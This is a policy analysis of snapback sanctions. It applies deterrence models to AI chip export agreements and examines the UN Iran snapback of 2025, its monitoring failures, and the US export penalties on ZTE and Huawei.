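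A long-lasting agreement does not solve the problem. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement becomes easier to enforce but harder to reach. Each side has more to lose if cooperation collapses, but better terms are also worth more because they will last longer. If a breach reopens the terms of a chip agreement, an important buyer may therefore have reason to hold out for a favourable settlement.

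A sender with many customers has a stronger reason to refuse to settle. If it lets one off, the others will lower their estimates of *q*, and the damage could exceed what the sender saved by settling. This reason applies only if the other customers can see what happened, so the secrecy of G42's and Humain's conditions removes much of the pressure to refuse.

Not every settlement weakens an agreement. If the operator accepts inspections that raise the detection rate from 30 to 50 per cent, its expected loss from another breach is $0.5 billion even at *q* = 0.5, which is enough to deter the operator. But other buyers may conclude that a first breach carries little penalty.

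### When compliance offers no protection

A threat can also fail because the target expects to lose access however it behaves. Let *r* be the chance that the sender ends access for reasons unrelated to the target's conduct, such as a change in foreign policy. A breach then hurts the target only if it would otherwise have kept its access, so the expected penalty falls to *p* × *q* × *L* × (1 − *r*). In the example with *q* = 0.9, the threat stops working once *r* exceeds about 26 per cent.

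Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. A sender has to convince the target that it will punish a breach and also that it will not punish compliance, but the steps that make the threat more believable can make the assurance less so. Pauly studied pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and identified three reasons why targets fear punishment even if they comply:

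- The sender has several demands and may keep punishing the target over those it has not met.
- Other governments or institutions can impose penalties of their own.
- A concession may reveal past misconduct and lead to new demands.

The sender can address these problems by attaching separate penalties to separate demands, controlling anyone who could spoil the deal, and telling the target what the sender already knows about its misconduct.

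American chip policy makes it difficult to assure a partner that it will keep its access if it complies. BIS can revoke a licence without a breach, and G42's licence-free access can lapse even if the company complies. Congress could also tighten controls that the administration had agreed to relax.

Greater power can make a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, according to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They found this when they asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how to respond to Chinese demands in a hypothetical dispute, varying China's power and its history of restraint. A record of restraint made China's assurances more believable, and respondents were more willing to accept the demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Survey respondents may not behave like managers deciding whether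 to divert chips, but the experiment isolates the effect of assurances, which is hard to do with historical cases.

There is also some historical evidence for this. Cebul and colleagues argue that Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected the United States to seek his removal anyway. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not seek his removal. The United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011, which may have made others less likely to believe similar assurances.

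### How often have threats worked?

The best-known count of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Their 1990 edition judged sanctions successful in 40 of 115 episodes since 1914, about a third, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. For sanctions that began after 1973, the rate was 24 per cent. A later count of 224 episodes again found success in a third of them, although Hufbauer acknowledges in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that the team applied "tolerant standards", counting sanctions as successful if they contributed significantly to the result.

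The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, which would put the success rate at about 4 per cent. He concluded that in most of the others, military force had decided the outcome, the target had not conceded, or the case was an ordinary trade dispute. Elliott defended the original study, and Pape repeated his criticism in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap comes from what each side counts as a success. If a target gives in to sanctions and a military threat together, Hufbauer and his co-authors can say the sanctions contributed, while Pape wants evidence that they worked without the threat.

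Both counts should be treated with caution. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, describes the data as qualitative and the cases as too varied to generalise from easily. Statistical models using the study's economic and political variables also explained the outcomes poorly.

These studies concentrated on sanctions that governments had imposed. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) also includes threats, with 1,412 cases compiled from newspapers and other records. In 567 of them, or 40 per cent, the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The target gave way at least partly in 384 cases, which is 27.2 per cent of the total, or 37.5 per cent of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Adding negotiated settlements raises successes to 576, which is 40.8 per cent of all cases and about 56 per cent of those with a known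 outcome. Settlements are weaker evidence of success, because the sender usually gives something up too.

Sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51 per cent of cases with known outcomes, compared with 31 per cent for sanctions by a single country. This fits the argument that a coalition leaves the target with fewer alternatives, but governments may also find it easier to form coalitions in cases they are likely to win.

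American threats have a weaker record. Pauly reports success rates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent from three counts, which include military threats. The United States has rarely lacked the power to hurt its targets, so Pauly takes the low rates as a sign that a threat's severity alone is not enough to make it succeed.

These figures don't directly measure how well a chip snapback would work. Morgan and colleagues' data end in 2005 and cover only sanctions against countries, not export bans against individual companies. In many of the cases, the sender also demanded that the target change an existing policy, whereas a snapback is meant to keep the target from breaking a promise. Cebul and colleagues, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, explain that assurances are easier to believe when the target only has to refrain from acting, because the sender is already showing restraint. A snapback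 should therefore be better at deterring a breach than at persuading the target to reverse one.

### Successful threats leave few traces

A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before the sender imposes them. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore concludes that most successful coercion should succeed at the threat stage. A study that counts only imposed sanctions will include too many stubborn targets and make economic coercion look less effective than it is. Morgan and colleagues' data partly support this. Of their 576 successes, 262 (45 per cent) came at the threat stage, which is a large share but not the majority that Drezner's argument predicts.

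Adding explicit threats does not solve the problem for snapbacks, which threaten a target from the day it signs. Morgan and colleagues excluded such standing threats unless they became relevant to a particular country. For example, if a country at first complies with a new US law on nuclear proliferation but later breaks it, the case begins with the violation. A country that always complies never enters the data. The rule is sensible because counting every law-abiding country as a success would vastly exaggerate the power of threats, but it also leaves out the cases in which a snapback worked as intended.

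Studying only breaches can understate how often the threat of suspension works. In a hypothetical set of 100 agreements, 80 targets comply and 20 commit a breach that the sender detects. Suspension brings five of the 20 back into compliance, so a researcher who studies only the breaches will report a success rate of 25 per cent. But if the threat deterred 30 of the 80 compliant targets, and the other 50 never wanted to cheat, then the threat stopped or corrected 35 of the 50 targets that were tempted (the 30 it deterred and the 20 that cheated), or 70 per cent. To calculate that figure, the researcher would need to know which of the compliant targets had been tempted.

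Undetected breaches create the opposite error. If a sender catches only 30 per cent of breaches and knows of 20, it has missed roughly 47 more among the targets that appear to comply. Most of the apparent successes would then be undetected failures. A lack of reported chip diversion could likewise mean that the threat is working or that monitoring is poor.

Researchers have begun to look for threats that work without formal action. An April 2025 version of *Geoeconomic Pressure* tried to measure them using what companies and analysts say about government pressure. This method could detect when a company cancels a sale because it fears a future export ban, which a list of imposed sanctions would miss. It is less likely to reveal secret diversion, since executives have no reason to discuss it with investors. Governments could get better evidence by inspecting a random sample of buyers, including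 those they do not suspect, and using the results to estimate how many breaches they normally miss.

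## Did the veto-proof United Nations snapback on Iran work?

The Security Council wrote an automatic sanctions clause twenty years before the Iran deal, at the end of the war in Bosnia. In November 1995, the day after the parties initialled a peace agreement in Dayton, Ohio, the Council's *Resolution 1022* suspended sanctions on Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The sanctions would return automatically on the fifth day after the Secretary-General reported that Yugoslavia had failed to sign the final text on the agreed date and that the other parties were ready to sign.

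A second trigger covered conduct after the signing. The commander of the international force or the High Representative, the civilian official overseeing the settlement, could report that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were failing significantly to meet their obligations. The suspension would then end on the fifth day unless the Council decided otherwise, and any permanent member could have vetoed that decision.

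The default rule therefore already favoured the return of sanctions, but only international officials, not a rival government, could start the process. The Council also promised to end the sanctions for good ten days after Bosnia's first free elections if Bosnian Serb forces had withdrawn as agreed. Yugoslavia signed in December 1995, and the Council ended the sanctions the following year without having restored them. The clause may have helped, but Yugoslavia had already initialled the agreement and might have signed it anyway.

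### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, several of which imposed sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on the programme and international monitoring in return for relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Resolution 2231 ended the old sanctions once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had confirmed Iran's first steps. Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out how the sanctions could return:

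1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Any Council member may then submit a draft resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the draft fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

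A Council resolution needs at least nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a draft to continue the relief could fail on either count. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, point out that this also gave the ten elected members some influence. If any seven members withheld their support, the sanctions would return even without a veto.

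In 1993, David Caron proposed avoiding the reverse veto by letting a super-majority of the Council end a resolution, which would have taken the blocking power away from the permanent members and strengthened the elected ones. Resolution 2231 did almost the opposite. Galbraith observes that each permanent member in effect kept a veto over sanctions relief after voting for it, provided it believed there had been a serious breach and waited 30 days. Germany and, in theory, Iran could also start snapback.

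Under the deal itself, a party with a complaint was supposed to take it first to the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's members, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers or a three-person advisory board could then take another 15 days, and the Commission had five more to consider the board's opinion. Galbraith adds these 35 days to the Council's 30 to get a minimum of 65 days between a complaint and the return of sanctions. If nobody had used the mechanism by 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231 would expire and the old sanctions would stay terminated.

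### The American attempt in 2020

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. It had already restored its own sanctions, and a UN embargo on selling heavy weapons to Iran was due to lapse that October.

In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), the US ambassador to the UN, Kelly Craft, based the American case on the resolution's wording. Paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" trigger snapback. Craft argued that this list was fixed until the Council amended it. She said the drafters had added the word "State" to exclude the European Union and could also have limited the right to governments still carrying out the deal. She also described the deal as a non-binding political arrangement, which the United States could leave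 without losing its rights under a separate Council resolution.

European governments had rejected this reading before the United States acted on it. According to Sievers and Daws, these governments held that a country that had withdrawn was no longer a "participant State". The American notice did not bring the sanctions back, and the UN Secretariat dates their return to 2025.

The drafters settled how the Council would vote but not who would decide whether a snapback notice was valid. A default rule takes effect without further agreement only if other governments accept that it has been triggered.

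### The European notice in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had begun the dispute process in January 2020, after Iran dropped the last operational limits on its uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The deal capped that share at 3.67 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. The three governments reportedly wanted to save the deal, and the Joint Commission's time limit was soon extended without a new deadline. They did not notify the Council for another five and a half years, and by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

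France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the clause expired. They could have kept the threat in reserve until 18 September, but a later notice would not have left time for the 30-day period to run. The expiry date gave them a reason to use the snapback before they lost it.

Along with the notice, the three governments offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and held talks with the United States. On 9 September, twelve days after the notice, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on resuming inspections. This is the best evidence that the threat influenced Iran, although Iran also had other reasons to talk to the agency after the Israeli and American air strikes that June. France concluded that the agreement was not enough. Its representative told the Council that Iran had neither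 resumed cooperation nor disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With so few votes in favour, the draft resolution would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto.

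The reversed procedure still mattered, because Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions even if the same nine governments had supplied exactly the number of votes required. On 26 September those two countries proposed extending the deal until 18 April 2026 and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned the next day, on the schedule the drafters had set ten years earlier.

### The dispute over whether it happened

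Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. Russia had set out its objections before the notice, in Dmitry Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). Its main procedural objection was that the Europeans had not completed the dispute stage. Russia said that the Joint Commission had never decided to open a formal dispute, and that the deal did not specify when the time limits began or how a case moved from one step to the next.

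This objection would have stopped the snapback if the Council had accepted it. By Galbraith's count, a new complaint and the Council's 30 days would have taken 65 days in total, so the Europeans would have had to start again by 14 August to finish before the clause expired. That date had already passed when they gave notice.

Russia also argued that a government cannot claim rights under an agreement it is breaking. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and in October 2023 the Europeans had kept sanctions they had promised to lift. On this view, Iran's reduced compliance from May 2019 was a lawful response to the American withdrawal, because the deal allowed a party with an unresolved complaint to stop meeting its own commitments. China likewise blamed the United States for depriving Iran of the deal's economic benefits.

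Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. France said that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, as the IAEA had documented. Unlike the United States in 2020, all three European governments were still in the deal, so nobody could say they had lost standing by leaving it.

The Europeans have the stronger case on the wording of the resolution. Paragraph 11 does not require a state to complete the dispute stage before giving notice, or to have kept to the deal itself. It mentions the dispute stage only in saying that the Council intends to take into account any opinion from the deal's advisory board. Galbraith argued in 2015 that the state must believe in good faith that there is a serious breach, but with Iran enriching to 60 per cent, it is hard to argue that the Europeans did not believe this.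 Russia's procedural point is harder to dismiss, because the deal's text puts notice to the Council after the dispute steps, which the parties left unfinished in 2020. How much this matters depends on whether the deal's procedure limits the rights in the resolution, and no court has ruled on that.

Whether Resolution 2231 expired also depends on whether the European notice was valid. Under paragraph 12, a snapback cancels paragraph 8, which would otherwise have ended the resolution after ten years. If the notice was invalid, the old sanctions stayed terminated and the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Iran still held that position on 2 December 2026, when it objected to a new report by the Secretary-General, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

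The UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans and restored the official sanctions list, as recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. But governments carry out UN sanctions through their own laws, and the Secretariat cannot make them comply. Galbraith had anticipated that if a state triggered the clause in obvious bad faith, others would have grounds to treat the relief as continuing and decline to restore the sanctions. This safeguard against abuse also gives a government that opposes the sanctions a legal argument for ignoring them.

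### The trigger escaped the veto, but the monitoring did not

UN sanctions usually depend on two bodies. A committee of all 15 Council members handles reports of violations and decides which people and companies to add to the sanctions list. A panel of independent experts investigates evasion and reports to the committee. The Council had created the Iran committee under Resolution 1737 in 2006 and the panel in 2010.

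Resolution 2231 did not explicitly provide for the committee or the panel after a snapback. It stated only that the old resolutions would apply "in the same manner as they applied before". Sievers and Daws noted this gap in January 2020. They presumed that the committee would return and that the Council would probably reconstitute the panel. The committee returned only formally. The Council's members choose committee chairs by agreement, and Russia and China would not agree to one for Iran. The dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees.

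Another weakness of the panel was that its mandate lasted only a year at a time. In April 2026 the Secretariat proposed eight experts, and China and Russia rejected them all, according to diplomats cited by The National. The panel had still not begun work when its mandate came up for renewal, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal on 17 September 2026.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
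|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal's term by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the Iran sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the Iran sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

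The last three votes had the same count, with Russia and China casting the only two votes against each time. They could not stop the meetings, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. Renewing the panel was a substantive decision, so their opposition defeated it. The drafters had made the return of sanctions independent of the veto, but left the appointments and renewals needed to monitor those sanctions under the ordinary rules.

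The negotiators could have given the panel its own default rule, such as keeping it in office until the Council voted to dissolve it. Sievers and Daws describe a similar practice in some sanctions committees, called negative consensus, under which a proposal passes unless every member rejects it. That rule could have given the Iran committee a chair and a panel despite Russian and Chinese opposition. But Russia and China would have had to accept the rule in 2015, when they were also being asked to give up their power to block the sanctions.

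In 2015 the drafters may not have expected a permanent member to abolish an established panel. Russia did so in March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea and ended 14 years of UN expert monitoring. The panel had been investigating Russia, and its last report documented Russian violations of the sanctions, according to Kenyon (2026) in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*. The Iran panel could have investigated Russia too, since Britain accuses Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

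AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* mentions a possible model for Iran, the monitoring team outside the UN that replaced the North Korea panel and includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States was promoting a multinational body of this kind by October 2026. Russia and China could not veto its reports, but they could more easily dismiss them as the work of Iran's opponents. In June 2026 Liberia proposed a different stopgap, under which the UN Secretariat would report on the sanctions until the Council resolved its dispute.

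In September 2025, an analyst told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the test of the snapback would be whether the United States and Europe could recreate the expert panel. They could not, so the snapback failed by that standard.

### Enrichment and inspections

The restored sanctions freeze certain Iranian assets, ban arms deals and restrict Iran's missile programme. Resolution 1737 also requires Iran to suspend all enrichment, whereas the 2015 deal allowed it up to 3.67 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching, but attribute this to war damage at the Natanz and Fordow plants. The strikes on the plants took place in June 2025, three months before the sanctions returned, so the snapback cannot explain the damage.

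The IAEA also cannot confirm that Iran has stopped enriching uranium. It is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In its November 2026 report, the agency could not account for Iran's existing stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that the highly enriched uranium would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

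Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the June 2025 strikes. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since. The Cairo agreement might have let them back in, but Iran took no steps to carry it out and formally ended it on 20 November 2025, the same day the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium. A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 inspectors could visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

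Inspections stopped mainly because of the strikes. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. The snapback may have made the situation worse. Iran had warned of countermeasures if the sanctions returned, and within two months of their return it abandoned the Cairo agreement. But it might have ended the agreement anyway after the board's demand.

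The IAEA's board could act where the Security Council could not, because none of its members has a veto. It adopted the November 2025 demand by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, over Russian and Chinese opposition, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. In September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. These votes kept the issue on the agenda but did not get inspectors into the plants, because a monitoring body that no state can veto still needs the target's permission to enter.

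### Oil and arms

The restored UN resolutions do not ban Iranian oil exports, so changes in Iran's oil sales would be poor evidence of whether the snapback worked. The pressure on oil comes mainly from US secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties, such as foreign banks, for dealing with a sanctioned target. Since the 2026 war began, fighting around the Strait of Hormuz and an American maritime blockade have also disrupted Iran's trade.

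Evasion of the American sanctions remains large. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the US Treasury identified about $14.7 billion in transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 that may be linked to Iran's shadow banking network. That total combines almost nine months before the snapback with eleven months after it, so it cannot show whether the UN sanctions made any difference.

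The arms trade is a fairer test because the snapback restored UN restrictions on it that had expired under the deal's timetable. Massoud reports that the United States accuses Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and Iran of exporting weapons to Russia, Venezuela and Africa. If Russia did make those deliveries, a permanent member of the Security Council ignored the embargo within months of its return. The United States is at war with Iran, so its claims need independent checking, which was the expert panel's job.

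The sanctions may still have hindered trade with governments that accept them. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) that the G7 countries said in November 2026 they would continue to implement the restored measures. But most G7 members were already unlikely to sell Iran weapons. An embargo has the most effect on suppliers that would otherwise sell, and the likely suppliers, Russia and China, reject this one.

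### Why the threat did not hold Iran to the deal

Iran largely kept to the deal's nuclear limits until 2019. The threat of snapback may have contributed, but so may the economic benefits Iran expected from complying. Iran began to abandon the limits a year after the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, even though the UN snapback clause had not changed.

By then, American sanctions already cut Iran off from many foreign banks and oil buyers, whether or not it complied, so the return of UN sanctions would add only part of the original penalty. Snapback also guarantees the return of sanctions only if a government sends a notice. The Europeans waited more than five years after their first formal complaint, which gave Iran reason to doubt that they would send one.

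## What happened when large companies lost export privileges?

BIS can cut off a company without a Security Council vote or another government's consent. It did this to two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei from 2019. In 2025 it also withdrew standing permissions from plants in China owned by Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan. ZTE's case is the closest to a true snapback because only ZTE had agreed to its penalty in advance.

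| | ZTE | Huawei | Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | False statements to BIS about disciplining staff | Violations of Iran sanctions, alleged in 2019 and proved in court in 2026 | None alleged |
| Trigger | BIS activated a suspended denial order | BIS decided to list the company | BIS decided to end the permissions |
| Penalty | Seven-year ban on US-controlled goods | Licence requirement, which BIS widened in 2020 | Annual licences that exclude expansion and upgrades |
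| Damage | Main operations stopped within weeks | Revenue fell, then almost recovered by 2025 | Plants kept access to equipment, but SK Hynix could not fill an empty production hall |
| Way back | New settlement after about two months | None set out | None offered |
| Later conduct | On probation until 2028, under investigation for bribery | Replaced US technology with its own | More spending on existing lines in China |

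### ZTE's suspended ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 but repeatedly extended a temporary licence that let American suppliers keep dealing with it, according to Fortune (2017). A year later ZTE settled and admitted 380 violations of the export regulations: a conspiracy to supply telecoms equipment to Iran, 283 unlicensed shipments to North Korea and 96 acts of evasion that obstructed the investigation. In early 2016 it had set up a team of employees to destroy or alter records of its Iranian business. Any member who talked faced a penalty of 1 million yuan, according to the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

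ZTE's penalties totalled $1.19 billion: $661 million to the Commerce Department, $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and $101 million to the Treasury. BIS suspended $300 million of the Commerce penalty for seven years, so ZTE paid $892 million. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it. Both suspensions required ZTE to commit no further export violations, submit six audit reports and answer BIS's questions truthfully. If ZTE failed, BIS could collect the $300 million, activate the denial order, or do both. The denial order stayed suspended until an official decided otherwise, so the default favoured ZTE.

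In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. On 2 February 2018, BIS asked for details of their jobs, pay and bonuses. ZTE admitted by telephone on 6 March that it had not sent the reprimands it had described, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonus. BIS gave the company formal notice a week later and activated the full ban on 15 April, 72 days after its first request.

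ZTE stood to lose far more from this breach than it gained, and it said so in its defence. It asked why it would risk another $300 million and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait for an internal investigation. BIS answered that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the case and that no investigation could make ZTE's statements true.

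BIS was right on the law, but ZTE's question still needs an answer, because under the deterrence condition the company should have complied. Its managers may have expected BIS not to check, and BIS did take 14 months after the first letter to ask for proof. The people who decided to pay the bonuses may also not have expected to bear the penalty themselves. Some of the staff in question had helped to plan the evasion, and a former chief executive had approved the plan. A ban hurts shareholders and the whole workforce, so a threat that would deter the company may not deter the managers who run it.

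BIS could have chosen the milder penalty of collecting the $300 million. It decided against this because paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, and paying about a third as much again probably wouldn't either. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that ZTE's "egregious behavior cannot be ignored" (US Department of Commerce, 2018).

### How the ban ended

In early May 2018 ZTE announced that it had ceased its major operations. On 13 May, four weeks after the ban began, President Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". He cited the loss of Chinese jobs and acted against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

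ZTE lost 7.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2018, according to Caixin Global (2025), but that figure overstates the damage from the export ban. In June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, worth more than 6 billion yuan, to end the ban. If the company booked the fine in the same half-year, the fine accounts for most of the loss.

The fine was part of a second agreement, which ZTE signed on 7 June. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, ZTE also had to:

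- place $400 million in escrow with a US bank for ten years, from which BIS could take all or part after a breach;
- replace both boards of directors within 30 days, and dismiss every senior leader at or above the level of senior vice president;
- pay for a compliance coordinator, whom BIS would choose, with at least six staff and access to ZTE's export records and facilities;
- submit nine audit reports, and keep its export records in the United States or fully accessible from there;
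- let US officials check how it used controlled goods in China, outside the usual understanding between the two governments on such visits.

BIS imposed a new ten-year denial order and suspended it during the probation. ZTE gave up any right to an administrative appeal if BIS activated the order. The company deposited the $400 million in July, and the US Department of Commerce (2018) lifted the seven-year ban shortly afterwards, about three months after it began.

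### Weakness or a better bargain?

BIS had shown that it would impose a severe penalty for a fairly small breach, but the president then showed that the penalty might not last. After 2018, a company that broke a similar agreement could reasonably expect a few months without supplies and then a large fine, if its own government was willing to intervene. That is a serious punishment, but far milder than seven years without American parts. Trump cited the harm to the target's workers, which is the same harm that makes a cut-off powerful. If that harm leads the sender to relent, making the penalty more severe can make it less believable.

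ZTE's punishment was still heavy. The new fine was more than three times the $300 million that BIS could have collected under the first agreement, and the senior managers lost their jobs. Managers may not suffer when their company does, and dismissing them dealt directly with that problem. The coordinator and the inspections in China should also have made a further breach easier to detect.

The escrow account is probably the most believable threat in the second agreement. To collect the money, BIS only has to send an activation order to the bank, which must pay immediately. Collecting it wouldn't block American suppliers' sales or force Chinese factories to close, so a president would have less reason to intervene. But $400 million may be too little to deter a company that has already paid $1.9 billion. BIS had argued in April that another $300 million was unlikely to reform ZTE.

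### ZTE since 2018

The probation runs until June 2028. By December 2025, BIS had not activated the second ban. Compliance may have improved, but BIS may also have missed violations or been reluctant to repeat the events of 2018.

That month, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was investigating ZTE for bribing foreign officials, mainly in South America. The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US* reported that US officials were working on a settlement that could cost ZTE more than $1 billion, and possibly $2 billion or more. ZTE confirmed only that it was in "ongoing communications" with the department and said it would defend its rights (Rubenfeld, 2025, *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*).

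The investigation is little help in judging whether the second settlement worked, because the latest suspected bribe, which ThePrint dates to 2018, could have come before or after the June agreement. ThePrint also reports that ZTE's agreement with the Commerce Department complicates any bribery settlement. Bribery is not in itself an export violation, but ZTE's probation also requires it to comply with its 2017 plea agreement and sentence. If a bribery case put ZTE in breach of those, BIS would have grounds to activate a ten-year ban. Prosecutors who want only a fine would therefore need to know whether BIS intended to activate the ban.

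### Huawei had no settlement to return to

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, a few months after prosecutors charged it with violating sanctions on Iran. A temporary licence let American companies continue to support existing Huawei networks and phones until August 2020. Unlike ZTE, Huawei had no agreement that specified how much it had to pay, whom it had to dismiss or when its probation would end.

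At first Huawei could still buy many chips from foreign factories. In May 2020 BIS extended its controls to foreign goods made for Huawei with American technology or equipment, even if the goods never entered the United States. The controls reached as far as the German company Bosch, which settled with US authorities in June 2026 after two of its subsidiaries sold Huawei more than $70 million of sensors and car software without a licence between September 2020 and September 2024. Nine of the sensor models came under US rules because a supplier had used production equipment derived from controlled American technology (张, 2026, *德国博世因向华为供货被美国罚了4700万美元*).

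Bosch had misunderstood the rule. In August 2020, its compliance staff advised colleagues that products were unrestricted if less than 25 per cent of their parts were American. Nobody at Bosch reviewed that advice for four years, although other companies had warned it that the rule might apply. Bosch earned about $11.4 million in profit from the sales and agreed to pay BIS $36 million, according to The National Law Review's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination*. Bosch also promised to expand its trade compliance team from 2 people to 68. Although the ban covered one of the world's best-known companies, the sales came to light because Bosch reported them, not because BIS found them.

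BIS had meanwhile licensed some American sales to Huawei. In May 2024 it revoked several of these licences, including ones for Intel and Qualcomm, without publicly linking the decision to a new violation. Intel told investors that the revocation took effect immediately and that it expected revenue for that quarter to fall below the midpoint of its $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion forecast. Each revocation left BIS with less that it could threaten to take away from Huawei.

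Huawei's revenue reached a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, fell sharply over the next few years and recovered to about 880 billion yuan in 2025, according to CNews' *Huawei получила рекордную выручку несмотря на американские санкции* (2026). In 2025 it had the largest annual share of the Chinese smartphone market for the first time since 2020, with 16.4 per cent of sales. Its share rose to 21.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, although total shipments in China fell by 15.4 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Huawei возглавила рынок смартфонов и сильно отрывается от конкурентов в Китае* (2026).

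Some of this recovery came from replacing the technology Huawei had lost. The two latest versions of its own operating system ran on more than 40 million devices. Developers had trained at least 43 large language models on Ascend chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's AI processors, according to CNews. The number of models does not show how good they are or how much extra the training cost. The revenue figure also does not show how large Huawei would have become with American chips, and five years of missed growth is a lot for a technology company. But the ban did not put Huawei out of business, and it gave Huawei and its customers a strong reason to develop substitutes.

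Huawei might have developed substitutes for American parts anyway, because ZTE's near-collapse a year before Huawei's listing had already shown Chinese companies the danger of relying on them. Still, a company that cannot regain access has no other option to weigh against the cost of substitutes, whereas ZTE could get its supplies back by paying and accepting supervision.

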